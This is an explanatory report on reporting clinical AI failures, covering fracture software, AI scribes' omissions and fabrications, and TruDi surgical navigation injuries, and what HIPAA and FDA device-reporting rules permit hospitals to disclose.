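# Patient confidentiality and the reporting of clinical AI failures

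## How a clinical AI error becomes a report

A clinical AI tool is software that uses machine learning to inform, document or guide patient care. Hospitals use these tools to look for fractures on X-rays, estimate which patients may develop sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and write up consultations. The tools make errors, and hospitals can often learn from each other's errors because many buy the same products. But describing an error usually involves describing a patient, and in the United States HIPAA, a 1996 privacy law, limits what providers may disclose about patients. Hospitals also have other reasons to keep quiet, since an injured patient may sue and a vendor's contract may restrict what customers can say about its software.

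Confidentiality can prevent an error from being reported only after someone has recognised it. Much therefore depends on whether a clinician notices when a tool gives a wrong answer.

Safety staff use the term "patient safety event" for an act, omission or failure in care that harmed a patient or could have. An event that someone catches before it reaches the patient is a near miss. For example, an AI tool might add a penicillin allergy that the patient never mentioned to a clinical note, and the doctor might delete the line before signing. Near misses are the easiest events to forget because they harm no one, but *AI Safety in Health Systems*, a white paper from Duke University (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), points out that they often outnumber events that cause harm and expose the same weaknesses.

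### The tools and how they fail

Image-analysis tools mark suspected findings on scans and X-rays. Like human readers, they sometimes miss a finding or mark one that is not there. Glinkowski, Kamiński and Obuchowicz (2026) reviewed the research in *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* and concluded that doctors who use AI as a second reader generally miss fewer fractures, with the largest gains among the least experienced. But the tools' accuracy varies. They do well on hips and limbs, worse than specialist radiologists on the neck, and markedly worse when a patient has several fractures at once.

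Errors can also be concentrated in one group of patients. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested a tool on children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a rare condition that makes bones brittle. In 86 instances, most of the radiologists disagreed with the AI, and they were right in 76. About two-thirds of the AI's errors in those 76 were missed fractures. These figures cover only disagreements, so they don't give an overall error rate, but they do show where a hospital should not rely on the tool.

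Risk-prediction tools estimate the chance of a future event such as sepsis. Joyce and colleagues cite analyses in which models trained on skewed historical data underestimated risk in non-white patients, which led to fewer alerts and later treatment. These models also become less accurate as patients or clinical routines change, a problem called drift that isn't visible in any single prediction.

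Ambient scribes record a consultation and draft the clinical note. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and checked the resulting 565 notes. They verified at least one failure in 31.3% of the notes. Many failures concerned allergies and medication, and some notes gave the patient an invented identity. Two of the products wrote up telephone calls as physical examinations. In one call, the clinician said that an examination was impossible, but the note described the patient's rash. Scribes also leave things out, which is harder to spot because the reader has to remember what is missing.

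Fox and colleagues measured the 31.3% rate without giving the products a patient record, which a hospital's own installation might supply. The rate falls to 24.8% without the invented identities and dates. The counting standard matters far more. On a sample of the same notes, the share with a verified failure ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on how strictly the reviewers judged. Two hospitals with equally good scribes could therefore report very different error rates.

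Chatbots answer questions from patients or clinicians. They can state false things fluently, which can lead people to trust them too much. Surgical guidance software builds a model of the patient's anatomy from scans and helps the surgeon place instruments. An error in this software can lead the surgeon to put an instrument in the wrong tissue.

### Five steps from error to lesson

Suppose a woman falls on her hand and goes to an emergency department at night. AI software marks nothing on her X-ray, the junior doctor sees nothing either, and she goes home with a broken wrist. Before another hospital can learn from this, someone must notice the miss, attribute it at least partly to the AI, report it inside the hospital and share it outside with enough detail for the recipients to act.

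The doctor on duty will struggle to notice that the AI missed something, because the lack of an alert seemed to confirm the doctor's own reading. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, describes this problem in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) as part of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions. The bias includes failing to act because the system gave no prompt. Its effect can be large. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers had simulated the AI and made it wrong in 12 of 40 cases, so the figures do not apply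 directly to a working hospital. Experiments also disagree on how much experience protects against the bias. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false AI findings on brain scans strongly influenced inexperienced readers and did not influence very experienced ones, though only nine readers took part.

So hospital staff probably discover the miss later, when a radiologist reviews the image or the woman returns in pain. If she goes to a different hospital, the first hospital's staff may never learn of it.

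Attributing an error to AI is even harder. A fracture missed with AI looks the same as one missed without it, and misses without AI are common. *Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence*, the protocol for a British trial, cites estimates that emergency departments misread between 3.7% and 8.7% of X-rays and miss a fracture as a result. Whoever reviews the woman's case could easily attribute the miss to the tired junior doctor. To consider the software's role, the reviewer must know that it ran on this image and what it showed. Joyce and colleagues found that staff do not always know which of their systems contain AI, that frequent updates can change a tool's risks, and that patients, who often raise the alarm about other kinds of harm, mostly cannot see these tools. The number of tools adds to the difficulty. Duke Health alone manages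 more than 100 algorithms, its head of AI governance said in Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*.

Even an error correctly attributed to the software may be weak evidence that the software is faulty. Glinkowski and colleagues put the typical sensitivity of fracture software, the share of real fractures it detects, in the high 80s to low 90s per cent, so software that performs as expected misses roughly one fracture in ten. A fault shows up only as a pattern, such as too many misses in one part of the body or after one update, and a single hospital may see too few cases to find it.

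The next step is a report inside the hospital. There are good figures on how often hospitals record harm in general, but none for AI. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in 2025 by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), examined 299 harm events among 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018. Hospitals had failed to record 49% of the events in any incident or surveillance system. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, staff did not regard 46% of the missed events as harm, and for another 18% recording was not standard practice. Staff could easily recall the woman with the injured wrist, put on a cast and never file a report.

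Hospitals then reported few of the recorded events externally. HHS OIG's companion memo, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), examined 94 events that hospitals had recorded. Federal programmes or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of these, but hospitals reported only five. They volunteered seven of the other 79. Two of the events that hospitals failed to report to their states had contributed to deaths. The sample is small, and the voluntary count excludes reports to patient safety organizations (PSOs), the federally listed bodies that collect confidential safety reports, because the law protects that information. The reasons the inspector general recorded for missed reports were that staff wrongly thought an event fell outside the criteria or could not establish whether anyone had reported it. Hospitals were already losing most of their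 safety information before AI made errors harder to recognise.

Finally, the report needs detail. "AI missed a fracture" is useless to another hospital, which needs to know the product, the version, the part of the body and the kind of patient. Some of this may be unavailable. Fox and colleagues could not obtain a version identifier for any of their three scribes. Some of it is also sensitive. If the patient was a child with osteogenesis imperfecta, the diagnosis is both the most useful fact in the report and the one most likely to reveal who the child is.

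### Who receives a report

No single body in the United States collects reports of clinical AI errors. The woman's hospital could send its account to several recipients, under different rules.

| Recipient | Is reporting mandatory? | Are reports public? |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital's own incident system | Hospital policy decides what staff must report | No |
| The vendor | Yes, if a regulated device may have caused a death or serious injury; otherwise the contract decides | No |
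| A PSO | No | No; federal law keeps them confidential |
| The state | In some states, mostly for serious harm | Varies; some states publish totals or analyses |
| The FDA | Yes for device manufacturers, and for hospitals after a death that a device may have caused; voluntary for clinicians and patients | Yes, with some details removed |
| An independent network, such as the one run by the safety non-profit ECRI | No | No |

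The systems in the state row differ widely. HHS OIG counted 26 states, plus the District of Columbia, with mandatory systems in October 2018, and most of those systems covered only a narrow set of serious events. Pennsylvania has a broader requirement. Its hospitals must report events that could have caused harm as well as those that did, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *Pennsylvania's patient safety database tops 300,000 reports, a first in 2024*.

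### Which tools count as devices

Only the FDA channel is both mandatory and open to the public, and it covers only medical devices. All devices carry a duty of adverse event reporting, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). A great deal of clinical AI is not a device. In 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which took several kinds of software out of the definition, among them software for a facility's administrative support and software that serves as an electronic patient record. It also took out software that supports clinical decisions, provided that the software meets all four of these criteria:

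1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a diagnostic test or sensor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's history or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

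The FDA explains how it applies the criteria in its decision support guidance, which it revised on January 6, 2026 and reissued with a minor correction on January 29. Fracture software analyses an image, so it fails the first criterion and is a device. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is a device too, because it gives a specific output for an urgent decision, when there is no time to check the reasoning. Software that gives treatment recommendations to patients is also a device, since the third criterion covers only recommendations to professionals.

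Under the FDA's guidance, software fails the third criterion if it gives a doctor one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements. One of its examples is a program that suggests a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier prescriptions. On a plain reading, the requirements the FDA does not intend to enforce include adverse event reporting.

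Many scribes and administrative tools fall outside the FDA's authority, as Joyce and colleagues note. A scribe that only drafts notes makes no recommendations, so its work is closer to record-keeping than diagnosis. If the same product starts to suggest diagnoses, that function has to meet the four criteria. The distinction depends on what the vendor intends the software to do. That intent is a poor guide to how much harm an error can cause, since a wrong allergy in a signed note can hurt a patient as surely as a missed fracture.

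The FDA has not said which generative AI tools, including scribes and chatbots, count as medical devices. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on generative AI devices and took comments until October 19. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that the paper leaves this question open and that formal policy could be months or years away. By June 2026 the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI devices, and the Congressional Research Service found no generative tool among them.

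Another federal rule, which covers some software that is not a device, requires developers of certified health record systems to disclose how their predictive tools were built and tested. Hospitals need this kind of information to trace an error to its source. In January 2026, the health department proposed dropping the requirement. Michael Craige, who runs a company called Precoh, objects in The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* that each hospital would then have to get the information from vendors on its own. The proposal was not yet final when he wrote in August.

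### Four explanations for the silence

Hospitals hear little about one another's AI errors, possibly because staff do not recognise that the errors are the AI's. This would stop the process at the first two steps, before any question of confidentiality arises. If this explanation is right, reports of AI errors should also be scarce in hospitals' own incident systems. Privacy law does not forbid a nurse to file a report in her own hospital's system, and a vendor's contract is unlikely to. If these internal reports are scarce too, rules about outside disclosure cannot be the main cause.

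Vendor contracts may also limit reporting. A gag clause restricts a customer from disclosing a product's faults, and an indemnification clause can make the hospital bear the vendor's legal losses. Either could keep a hospital from disclosing an error it has recognised, or from naming the product involved. A vendor that holds the software's logs and version history can also make errors harder to attribute, even without a gag clause.

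Fear of lawsuits could stop a report earlier, because a written report may become evidence. A lawsuit is a realistic worry in the woman's case. According to the British trial protocol, missed and mistaken fracture diagnoses are the leading cause of successful legal claims over emergency care. Joyce and colleagues want policymakers to consider liability protection, meaning rules that shield those who report or share safety information from legal penalty. They drew on meetings with health systems, developers and regulators, so people in the field evidently have this worry, but they did not measure how many reports it suppresses. The same fear makes the check on internal systems harder to interpret, since a frightened clinician may not fill in the incident form either.

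The remaining explanation is privacy law, which applies mainly when information leaves the hospital. If it is the main obstacle, we would expect hospitals to have accounts of known AI errors that they would share if the law allowed, and they should be able to share most of these after removing the patient's identity. That seems feasible for a missed fracture, since other hospitals mostly need to know the product, the version and the part of the body. It is harder for an AI scribe's error, because the evidence is in the recorded conversation between patient and doctor.

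## What US privacy law allows when an AI scribe makes an error

Suppose a man tells his doctor that penicillin once gave him hives. An ambient scribe records the visit, but its draft note leaves out the allergy, and the doctor signs the note without noticing. Three weeks later a colleague relies on the note and prescribes amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, and the man has an allergic reaction. The hospital's safety staff suspect that the scribe caused the error and want to warn other hospitals that use it, but almost everything that could prove the error also identifies the patient.

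### How often scribes leave things out

Errors like this one are common. In the audit by Fox and colleagues, the largest group of failures involved allergies and medication lists, with about 47 distinct errors across 33 of the 142 consultations and all three products. In one case, the patient answered the clinician's question about allergies, but the note recorded a prescription and no allergy status. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer was inaudible and the scribe recorded a made-up allergy to aspirin, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

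At the University of California, Davis, 31 doctors used a scribe for two months in 2024 and rated 356 of their own draft notes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports that they found accidental omissions in 18% of the drafts and invented content in 11.5%. In 5.3% of the drafts, an error could have caused serious harm if nobody had corrected it. At that rate, the 7,545 notes from the pilot would include about 400 with such an error. This estimate is rough because the doctors were volunteers and most rated fewer notes than the project team requested.

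The hospital group MedStar Health tested two commercial scribes with scripts based on 11 real visits. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025) reports that the scribes made 127 errors in 44 draft notes, an average of 2.9 per note. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. In 2026, Raj Ratwani, a co-author who directs MedStar's human factors centre, called the number of errors in new AI tools "staggering" and said that MedStar's scribe evaluations find several in each patient encounter, Healthcare Innovation reported. That fits the study's average, but 13 of the 44 drafts had no errors.

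Error rates look much lower when researchers count single items instead of whole notes. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* describes a scribe that used video as well as sound to take simulated medication histories. The scribe got only 2% of 2,160 data points wrong, but one of those errors recorded a prawn allergy as no known allergies. Physicians' notes also contain errors. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's comparison that found invented content in 31% of its scribe's notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits.

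The man's doctor was not unusually careless, since omissions are hard to spot. Biro points out that they become harder to spot when clinicians review a note after seeing several more patients. At UC Davis, doctors changed nothing in 14.9% of the 960 notes for which the vendor could supply editing data, though some of the unchanged notes may have needed no changes. Ratwani described simulations in which 75% of physicians missed an error in an AI-drafted message to a patient. Clinicians who do catch errors may not think them worth reporting. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 British GPs who used scribes, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation, and 52% considered the errors insignificant or minor.

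### Proving the error, and deleting the proof

To show that the scribe dropped the allergy, the safety staff need the recording, which establishes that the man mentioned it. They also need the transcript, which helps to locate the fault. If the allergy is in the transcript, the software lost it while drafting the note, and if it is missing, the speech recognition probably failed. The staff also need the draft and the signed note, which they compare to rule out that the doctor deleted the line. Other hospitals can use the software version to check whether they are running the same product, and it is the only one of these items that contains nothing about the patient.

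The hospital may not have all the records of an error, because the vendor often holds the recordings and logs and can delete them. Burke and Schellmann (2024), in *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*, reported for the Associated Press that Nabla's AI scribe erased the original audio for what the company's chief technology officer said were "data safety reasons". More than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using the tool, and Nabla estimated that it had transcribed 7 million visits.

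Nabla had built the scribe on Whisper, an OpenAI speech recognition model that sometimes invents text. In one study, computer scientists found 187 cases of invented text in more than 13,000 clear audio snippets. After Nabla's tool erased the audio, nobody could check whether a sentence in the transcript had been invented. "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth," William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told the reporters. Nabla said it required clinicians to edit and approve each note. That check helps while the doctor still remembers the visit, but it could not help the colleague who read the man's note three weeks later.

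There are good reasons to delete recordings. Patients tell doctors things they tell nobody else, and a vendor that stores millions of these conversations is an attractive target for thieves. Patients who do not trust the arrangement may say less or refuse to be recorded. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California state lawmaker, told Burke and Schellmann that she had refused to let a health network share the audio of her child's appointment with technology companies.

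Recordings can also end up in court. The federal regulation *Uses and disclosures for which an authorization or opportunity to agree*, published in the eCFR, allows a hospital to hand over patient information in response to a court order. A hospital may also respond to a subpoena without a court order, usually after the party seeking the information has tried to notify the patient or sought an order restricting its use. A hospital might prefer not to have a recording that proves its doctor heard about an allergy and signed a note that omitted it, but a recording would protect the doctor if the patient had never mentioned the allergy.

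HIPAA's disclosure rules do not require a hospital to delete a recording after the note is signed. But according to HHS, the US health department, the hospital's contract with its vendor must require the vendor to return or destroy the patient information it holds when the contract ends, if that is feasible. A hospital that changes vendors and chooses destruction may lose its evidence of any errors it has not yet found.

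How long a hospital needs to keep a recording depends on how people discover errors. The UC Davis doctors typically reviewed their notes about four hours after the visit, so a few days' storage would have been enough for them, but not for the man with the allergy. A hospital could keep all recordings for a few months, or delete most of them quickly and keep a random sample for checking. It could also preserve any recording connected to a reported problem, but only if someone notices the problem before the deletion date. Any of these would reduce privacy somewhat, though much less than keeping everything indefinitely.

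### Who may receive identifiable evidence

If the hospital still has the recording, HIPAA generally requires the patient's written authorization before it discloses information that identifies him, unless one of the law's permissions applies. The hospital could ask him for an authorization covering any recipient, but it would have to explain the error to him, and he might refuse or sue. The patient can also tell anyone he likes, because HIPAA restricts providers, insurers and their contractors, not patients.

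Without the patient's authorization, a hospital can rely most usefully on the permission for "health care operations". The eCFR's *Definitions* includes quality improvement and patient safety activities in this term. The eCFR's *Uses and disclosures to carry out treatment, payment, or health care operations* allows a hospital to use identifiable information for its own operations, so its safety staff can listen to the recording, compare the notes and write a full internal report.

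Providers can also send the case to the scribe's vendor, which may already have most of the evidence. The vendor is a business associate, a contractor that handles protected health information for a provider under a HIPAA contract. It may use that information only as the contract or the law allows. If it passes patient data to a subcontractor, such as the supplier of its language model, the subcontractor must accept the same restrictions.

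The AI scribe's vendor is in a good position to find out whether the same error is happening elsewhere. HIPAA allows a business associate to combine patient information from several providers for analyses that relate to those providers' health care operations, a service called data aggregation. But the clause that permits this is optional in HHS's sample contract. HHS also advises the parties to specify whether the vendor may de-identify the data. Hospitals that leave these clauses out to protect their patients may make it harder for the vendor to find a fault that affects all the hospitals.

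HHS lists ten terms that every business associate contract must contain. None requires the vendor to tell the hospital that its software has been writing incorrect notes, although one requires it to report any improper use or disclosure of patient information. A hospital that wants to hear about errors at the vendor's other customers has to negotiate for that separately.

A PSO can receive the full account too. PSOs count as business associates when they collect and analyse patient information for providers, according to HHS's *Understanding Patient Safety Confidentiality*. HIPAA therefore does little to stop providers from sending a PSO the evidence. Sharing the lesson with others is harder, because federal law keeps a PSO's material confidential except in limited situations.

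#### The FDA and the vendor of a scribe

HIPAA separately permits some disclosures for public health. A hospital may disclose patient information to a public health authority legally authorised to collect it to prevent disease or injury. It may also disclose the information to a company responsible for an FDA-regulated product, for purposes such as reporting adverse events, fixing defects and organising recalls. HHS explains that the hospital only needs to suspect that the product caused the harm, because waiting for certainty would deprive the FDA and manufacturers of useful reports.

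These permissions clearly apply to fracture software, which is a medical device. Whether they apply to a scribe is less clear, because one that only writes notes is probably not a device, as Sandalow, Adams and Loud conclude in *FDA Oversight* (2025), a Bipartisan Policy Center brief. If the scribe had left out the allergy and then suggested amoxicillin, the hospital would have a much stronger case for using the permission tied to FDA-regulated products.

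The exclusions that Congress wrote for software do not fit scribes neatly. FDA's *Step 2* describes the one for administrative support, which covers work such as billing, scheduling and business analytics. Writing a clinical note is none of these. FDA guidance also describes the exclusion for patient records, which covers software that transfers, stores, converts or displays the equivalent of a paper chart, if it meets three conditions. One is that health professionals, or people they supervise, created, stored, transferred or reviewed the records. A doctor reviews a scribe's draft, but the scribe also composes the text, which is more than storing or displaying it.

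If the man's scribe is not a device, the permission tied to FDA-regulated products does not apply. The vendor can still receive the evidence as a business associate, but the hospital would need another basis for sending it to the FDA. It could argue that the FDA is a public health authority collecting information to prevent injury. However, the FDA's authority over software stops at devices, so it is unclear whether the law authorises the agency to collect patient information about other products. A cautious hospital would remove any details that identify the man before reporting to the FDA.

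#### Other hospitals and independent networks

The rule for sharing between hospitals is stricter. Under section 164.506(c)(4), a hospital may disclose identifiable information for another hospital's quality and safety work only if both have or had a relationship with the patient and the information concerns that relationship. If an ambulance took the man to a neighbouring hospital after his reaction, the two hospitals could work together to examine what happened. But a hospital that uses the same scribe and has never treated him could not receive the recording on this basis.

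This is reasonable for the man, who has no reason to expect a distant hospital to have his medical history. But the rule excludes most of the hospitals that need the warning. An exception covers organized health care arrangements, a legal category for providers that work together in certain ways, such as a hospital and the independent doctors who practise there. Members of an arrangement may share patient information for their joint operations. Two hospitals do not form one just by buying the same software.

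HIPAA has no special permission for an independent safety network, such as the one ECRI runs. A network could receive identifiable evidence if it signed a business associate contract with each hospital and analysed incidents on the hospital's behalf. It could not then pass the man's identity to its other members just because they belong to the same network.

#### Minimum necessary

Even when the law permits a disclosure, the hospital must usually limit it to the minimum necessary for its purpose. The eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* prohibits sending an entire medical record unless the hospital can specifically justify it. In this case, the vendor probably needs only the part of the recording in which the man mentions penicillin, the matching lines of the transcript and the two versions of the note.

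The rule also affects how much work a report takes. A hospital can write a standard protocol for disclosures it makes regularly, but it has to review others individually against its own criteria. A hospital that sends its vendor a scribe error every week can therefore settle the privacy questions once, while one that reports a single error a year may need its privacy officer to review each report from scratch.

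### Removing the patient's identity

Reporting an error is much easier if the recipient does not need to know who the patient is. HIPAA then allows the report to use either a limited data set, which HIPAA still protects, or fully de-identified data, to which HIPAA no longer applies.

The hospital makes a limited data set by removing 16 kinds of direct identifier, including names, telephone numbers, medical record numbers and full-face photographs. It may keep the date of the visit and the patient's age and town. The recipient must sign a data use agreement that limits what it may do with the information and forbids it from identifying or contacting the patient. The hospital may share the data only for research, public health or health care operations, but a hospital that receives the data does not need to have treated the patient.

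This allows the hospital to send a dated, detailed account of the missing allergy to a hospital in another state or to a network. The agreement takes time to arrange, which is a lot of work for one incident. A network could reduce that work by having all its members sign the same agreement.

A limited data set cannot include voice prints, which are measurements that can identify a speaker. A hospital must also remove them if it de-identifies data by removing the listed identifiers. The regulations do not specifically mention ordinary recordings, but software can make a voice print from one, and people often say names during a consultation. A hospital should therefore assume that the recording identifies the man. Leaving it out means losing the best evidence of what he said.

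#### Two ways to de-identify an account

The safe harbor method requires the hospital to remove 18 kinds of identifier, more than for a limited data set. These include nearly all geographic detail below state level, every part of a date except the year, and any other unique number, characteristic or code. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify the patient from what remains.

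The list covers identifiers of the patient's relatives, employers and household members as well as his own, so a transcript is laborious to clean. The man might mention his daughter's name, the factory where he works and the date of his operation in a single answer. A short written summary is easier to de-identify, and for this error it would often be enough. The hospital could name the scribe and its version and report that in 2026 it omitted a penicillin allergy that appeared in the transcript, that a clinician signed the note, and that the patient later took amoxicillin and had a reaction.

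The list includes "device identifiers and serial numbers," but the rule concerns identifiers of the patient and the people connected with him. The hospital can include a version number that thousands of hospitals share, since it doesn't identify anyone, but it has to remove a code that the vendor assigned to the man's visit, because that code identifies him.

Dates cause a more serious problem. Fox and colleagues had no version numbers for their three scribes, so they recorded when they had generated the notes. A hospital in the same position could use the date of the visit to work out which release made the error, but safe harbor allows it to disclose only the year, which is of little use if the vendor updates the product every few weeks. The hospital could report the most recent update it had installed, if anyone kept a record of it.

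The alternative, expert determination, is more flexible. A person with suitable statistical expertise assesses the information and documents why there is a very small risk that the expected recipient could identify the patient, even by combining it with other available information. The risk is higher when the patient has a rare condition or the event was unusual. An expert might allow the month of the visit in a report for a closed network but remove it from one for the public. The hospital has to find and probably pay the expert, so this method makes more sense for a regular flow of reports than for a single case.

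A hospital can still answer follow-up questions about a de-identified report. It may attach a code that lets its own staff find the case again, as long as the code is not derived from information about the patient and the hospital does not disclose how to trace it back to the patient. If a network receives three similar reports, it can ask each hospital to check whether the allergy was in the transcript.

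A hospital could also replace the recording by adapting a method from MedStar's study. The researchers transcribed real visits, removed the identifying details and had people read the scripts aloud to the scribes. The hospital could share a script of the exchange about penicillin, and others could use it to test their own software without hearing the man's voice. This would work best for errors in drafting. If the scribe missed the allergy because of an accent, background noise or two people speaking at once, a clean reading might not reproduce the error.

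#### Publishing the error in a journal

A journal's readers cannot all sign a data use agreement, so a published account needs the patient's authorization unless it is de-identified. Researchers can sometimes obtain a waiver to study identifiable records without asking each patient, but the waiver does not allow them to publish the patients' details.

Quality studies count as health care operations only if producing generalizable knowledge is not their primary purpose. A project that mainly aims to teach other hospitals may count as research, which has its own conditions. The boundary is not obvious, but hospitals can manage it. The UC Davis team ran its pilot as quality improvement, and the university's review board decided that it was not human subjects research. MedStar's board approved the use of existing patient data without new consent. Both teams published their error rates and examples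 of the scribes' errors.

Fox and colleagues avoided the privacy problem by using no real patients, and they published transcript evidence for all 618 of their findings. They still could not reproduce the scribes' notes at length, because the vendors' terms did not permit it.

### What staff think the law forbids

Hospitals may share less than HIPAA allows because staff misunderstand it. Federal agencies may have expected this. On a page archived in 2012, the FDA reassured clinicians that they could report safety problems with medical products without the patient's authorization, and HHS has published its own advice about suspected adverse events. But this advice doesn't show how many clinicians misunderstand HIPAA or how many reports that misunderstanding prevents. The HHS inspector general did not record privacy among the reasons for hospitals' missed reports.

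The law does give a nervous hospital a reason to refuse. Its permissions for safety work allow but do not require disclosure, so a hospital does not violate them by withholding a warning it could lawfully share. It can, however, face a penalty for sharing too much. Refusing is easier for staff who handle a report and are unsure which permission applies.

State laws can be stricter than HIPAA, and the hospital's contract with the vendor may add restrictions. Under HIPAA alone, the hospital could share the missing allergy without the patient's authorization in the following ways.

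| Recipient | Relevant parts of the recording, transcript and notes | Dated account without direct identifiers (limited data set) | De-identified account |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scribe's vendor | Yes, as a business associate | Yes | Yes |
| A PSO | Yes, as a business associate | Yes | Yes |
| The FDA | Yes, if the scribe's function is a device; otherwise unclear | Yes, with a data use agreement | Yes |
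| An independent network | Only if it is a business associate | Yes, with a data use agreement | Yes |
| A hospital that also treated the patient | Yes, for quality and safety work related to that treatment | Yes, with a data use agreement | Yes |
| A hospital that never treated the patient | Generally no | Yes, with a data use agreement | Yes |
| A journal, for publication | No | No | Yes |

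## FDA device reports and the TruDi surgical system

HIPAA permits a hospital to report a faulty medical device to the FDA and to include the patient's details. A separate FDA regulation requires some reports, and the agency publishes them in MAUDE, its public database of device reports, after removing some details. So when an AI tool counts as a device, a serious error should in principle become public. But the reports about the TruDi Navigation System, which guides surgeons during sinus operations, leave the most important questions about the system unanswered.

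### Who must report, and what

*Medical Device Reporting* (2021), Part 803 of the FDA's regulations, sets out the reporting duties of manufacturers, importers and "user facilities", which include hospitals, nursing homes and outpatient clinics. Physicians' offices have no duty to report, and distributors only have to keep records. The FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* summarises who must report to whom.

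| Who reports | Deaths | Serious injuries | Malfunctions | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | To the FDA | To the FDA | To the FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Importer | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Hospital or other user facility | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the manufacturer, or to the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | No duty | 10 working days |

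A manufacturer must report an event within five working days if it calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public, or if the FDA has asked for such reports in writing. Hospitals that file reports also send the FDA a yearly summary.

A serious injury is one that threatens the patient's life, causes permanent damage or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. A report is due if the device may have been a factor in the injury, even if the underlying problem was user error or poor labelling. Filing a report is not necessarily an admission of fault, and the company or hospital may deny that the device caused the harm.

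This threshold is low, but the hospital's deadline starts only when its medical staff have information that reasonably suggests the device contributed. Suppose the woman whose broken wrist the AI software missed later needs surgery to prevent permanent damage. The hospital has ten working days to tell the manufacturer, which then has 30 days to tell the FDA. If the person who reviews her case blames the tired junior doctor and never learns that the software ran, neither deadline starts. The hospital may decide not to report if a physician, nurse or other qualified person could reasonably conclude that the device played no part. It must keep the information behind that decision on file.

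If the wrist heals in a cast, the hospital probably does not have to report the failure, because nobody has suffered a serious injury and hospitals have no duty to report malfunctions. They can report them voluntarily through MedWatch, the FDA's safety reporting programme. The manufacturer must report certain malfunctions, but it often depends on customers to tell it about them.

Part 803 defines a malfunction as a device's failure to meet its performance specifications, including any claim on the label, or otherwise to perform as intended. The manufacturer must report a malfunction if a recurrence would probably kill or seriously injure someone, or play a part in doing so. This rule is easy to apply to a pump that stops, but much harder to apply to software that finds about nine fractures in ten, because an occasional miss is part of its normal performance. The manufacturer could reasonably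 decide that the software worked as intended on the woman's X-ray, but it would still have to report a serious injury if the software may have contributed to one.

### What the FDA removes before publication

Before publishing a report, the FDA deletes trade secrets and confidential commercial information, personal and medical details whose release would invade someone's privacy, and the names of people who reported voluntarily. It also withholds the hospital's identity from the public, although it may share that identity with the manufacturer and certain federal officials. A patient who asks for a report can see all the information in it about them.

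The FDA marks deletions in its public device reports with codes that show why the text was removed. According to the agency's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, "(b)(4)" replaces commercial secrets and "(b)(6)" replaces personal or medical information. The FDA normally leaves in the patient's age, sex, weight, race and ethnicity, and it added fields for this kind of information to make the public reports more informative. However, openFDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience*, a page of the agency's open data service, still gives a patient's age as an example of text that the FDA may remove.

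A public report can also give the full date of the event, which HIPAA's safe harbor method would reduce to the year. It can identify the version or model of the device, though the FDA removes the serial number. These details are most of what another hospital would want to know about a missed fracture. The FDA is more likely to remove a rare diagnosis. For example, if a report gives a child's age and the reporter's state, the FDA might reasonably delete the words "osteogenesis imperfecta".

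### The TruDi reports

In 2021 Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to TruDi, which had been on the market for about three years. Acclarent said the software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, a Reuters special report from February 2026, found that the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before this change, and at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events after it. According to these reports, which the FDA had not confirmed, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. In most of these cases, TruDi allegedly showed surgeons the wrong position for their instruments inside the patient's head. One patient leaked cerebrospinal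 fluid from the nose, and a surgeon punctured the base of another patient's skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

Both stroke patients sued in Texas. The same surgeon, Marc Dean, operated on Erin Ralph in June 2022 and Donna Fernihough in May 2023. Ralph alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" Dean. Surgeons later removed part of her skull to give her brain room to swell. Fernihough's suit alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology and added it despite Dean's warning that there were problems to resolve. Reuters could not verify the allegations in either suit, including whether Dean gave the warning.

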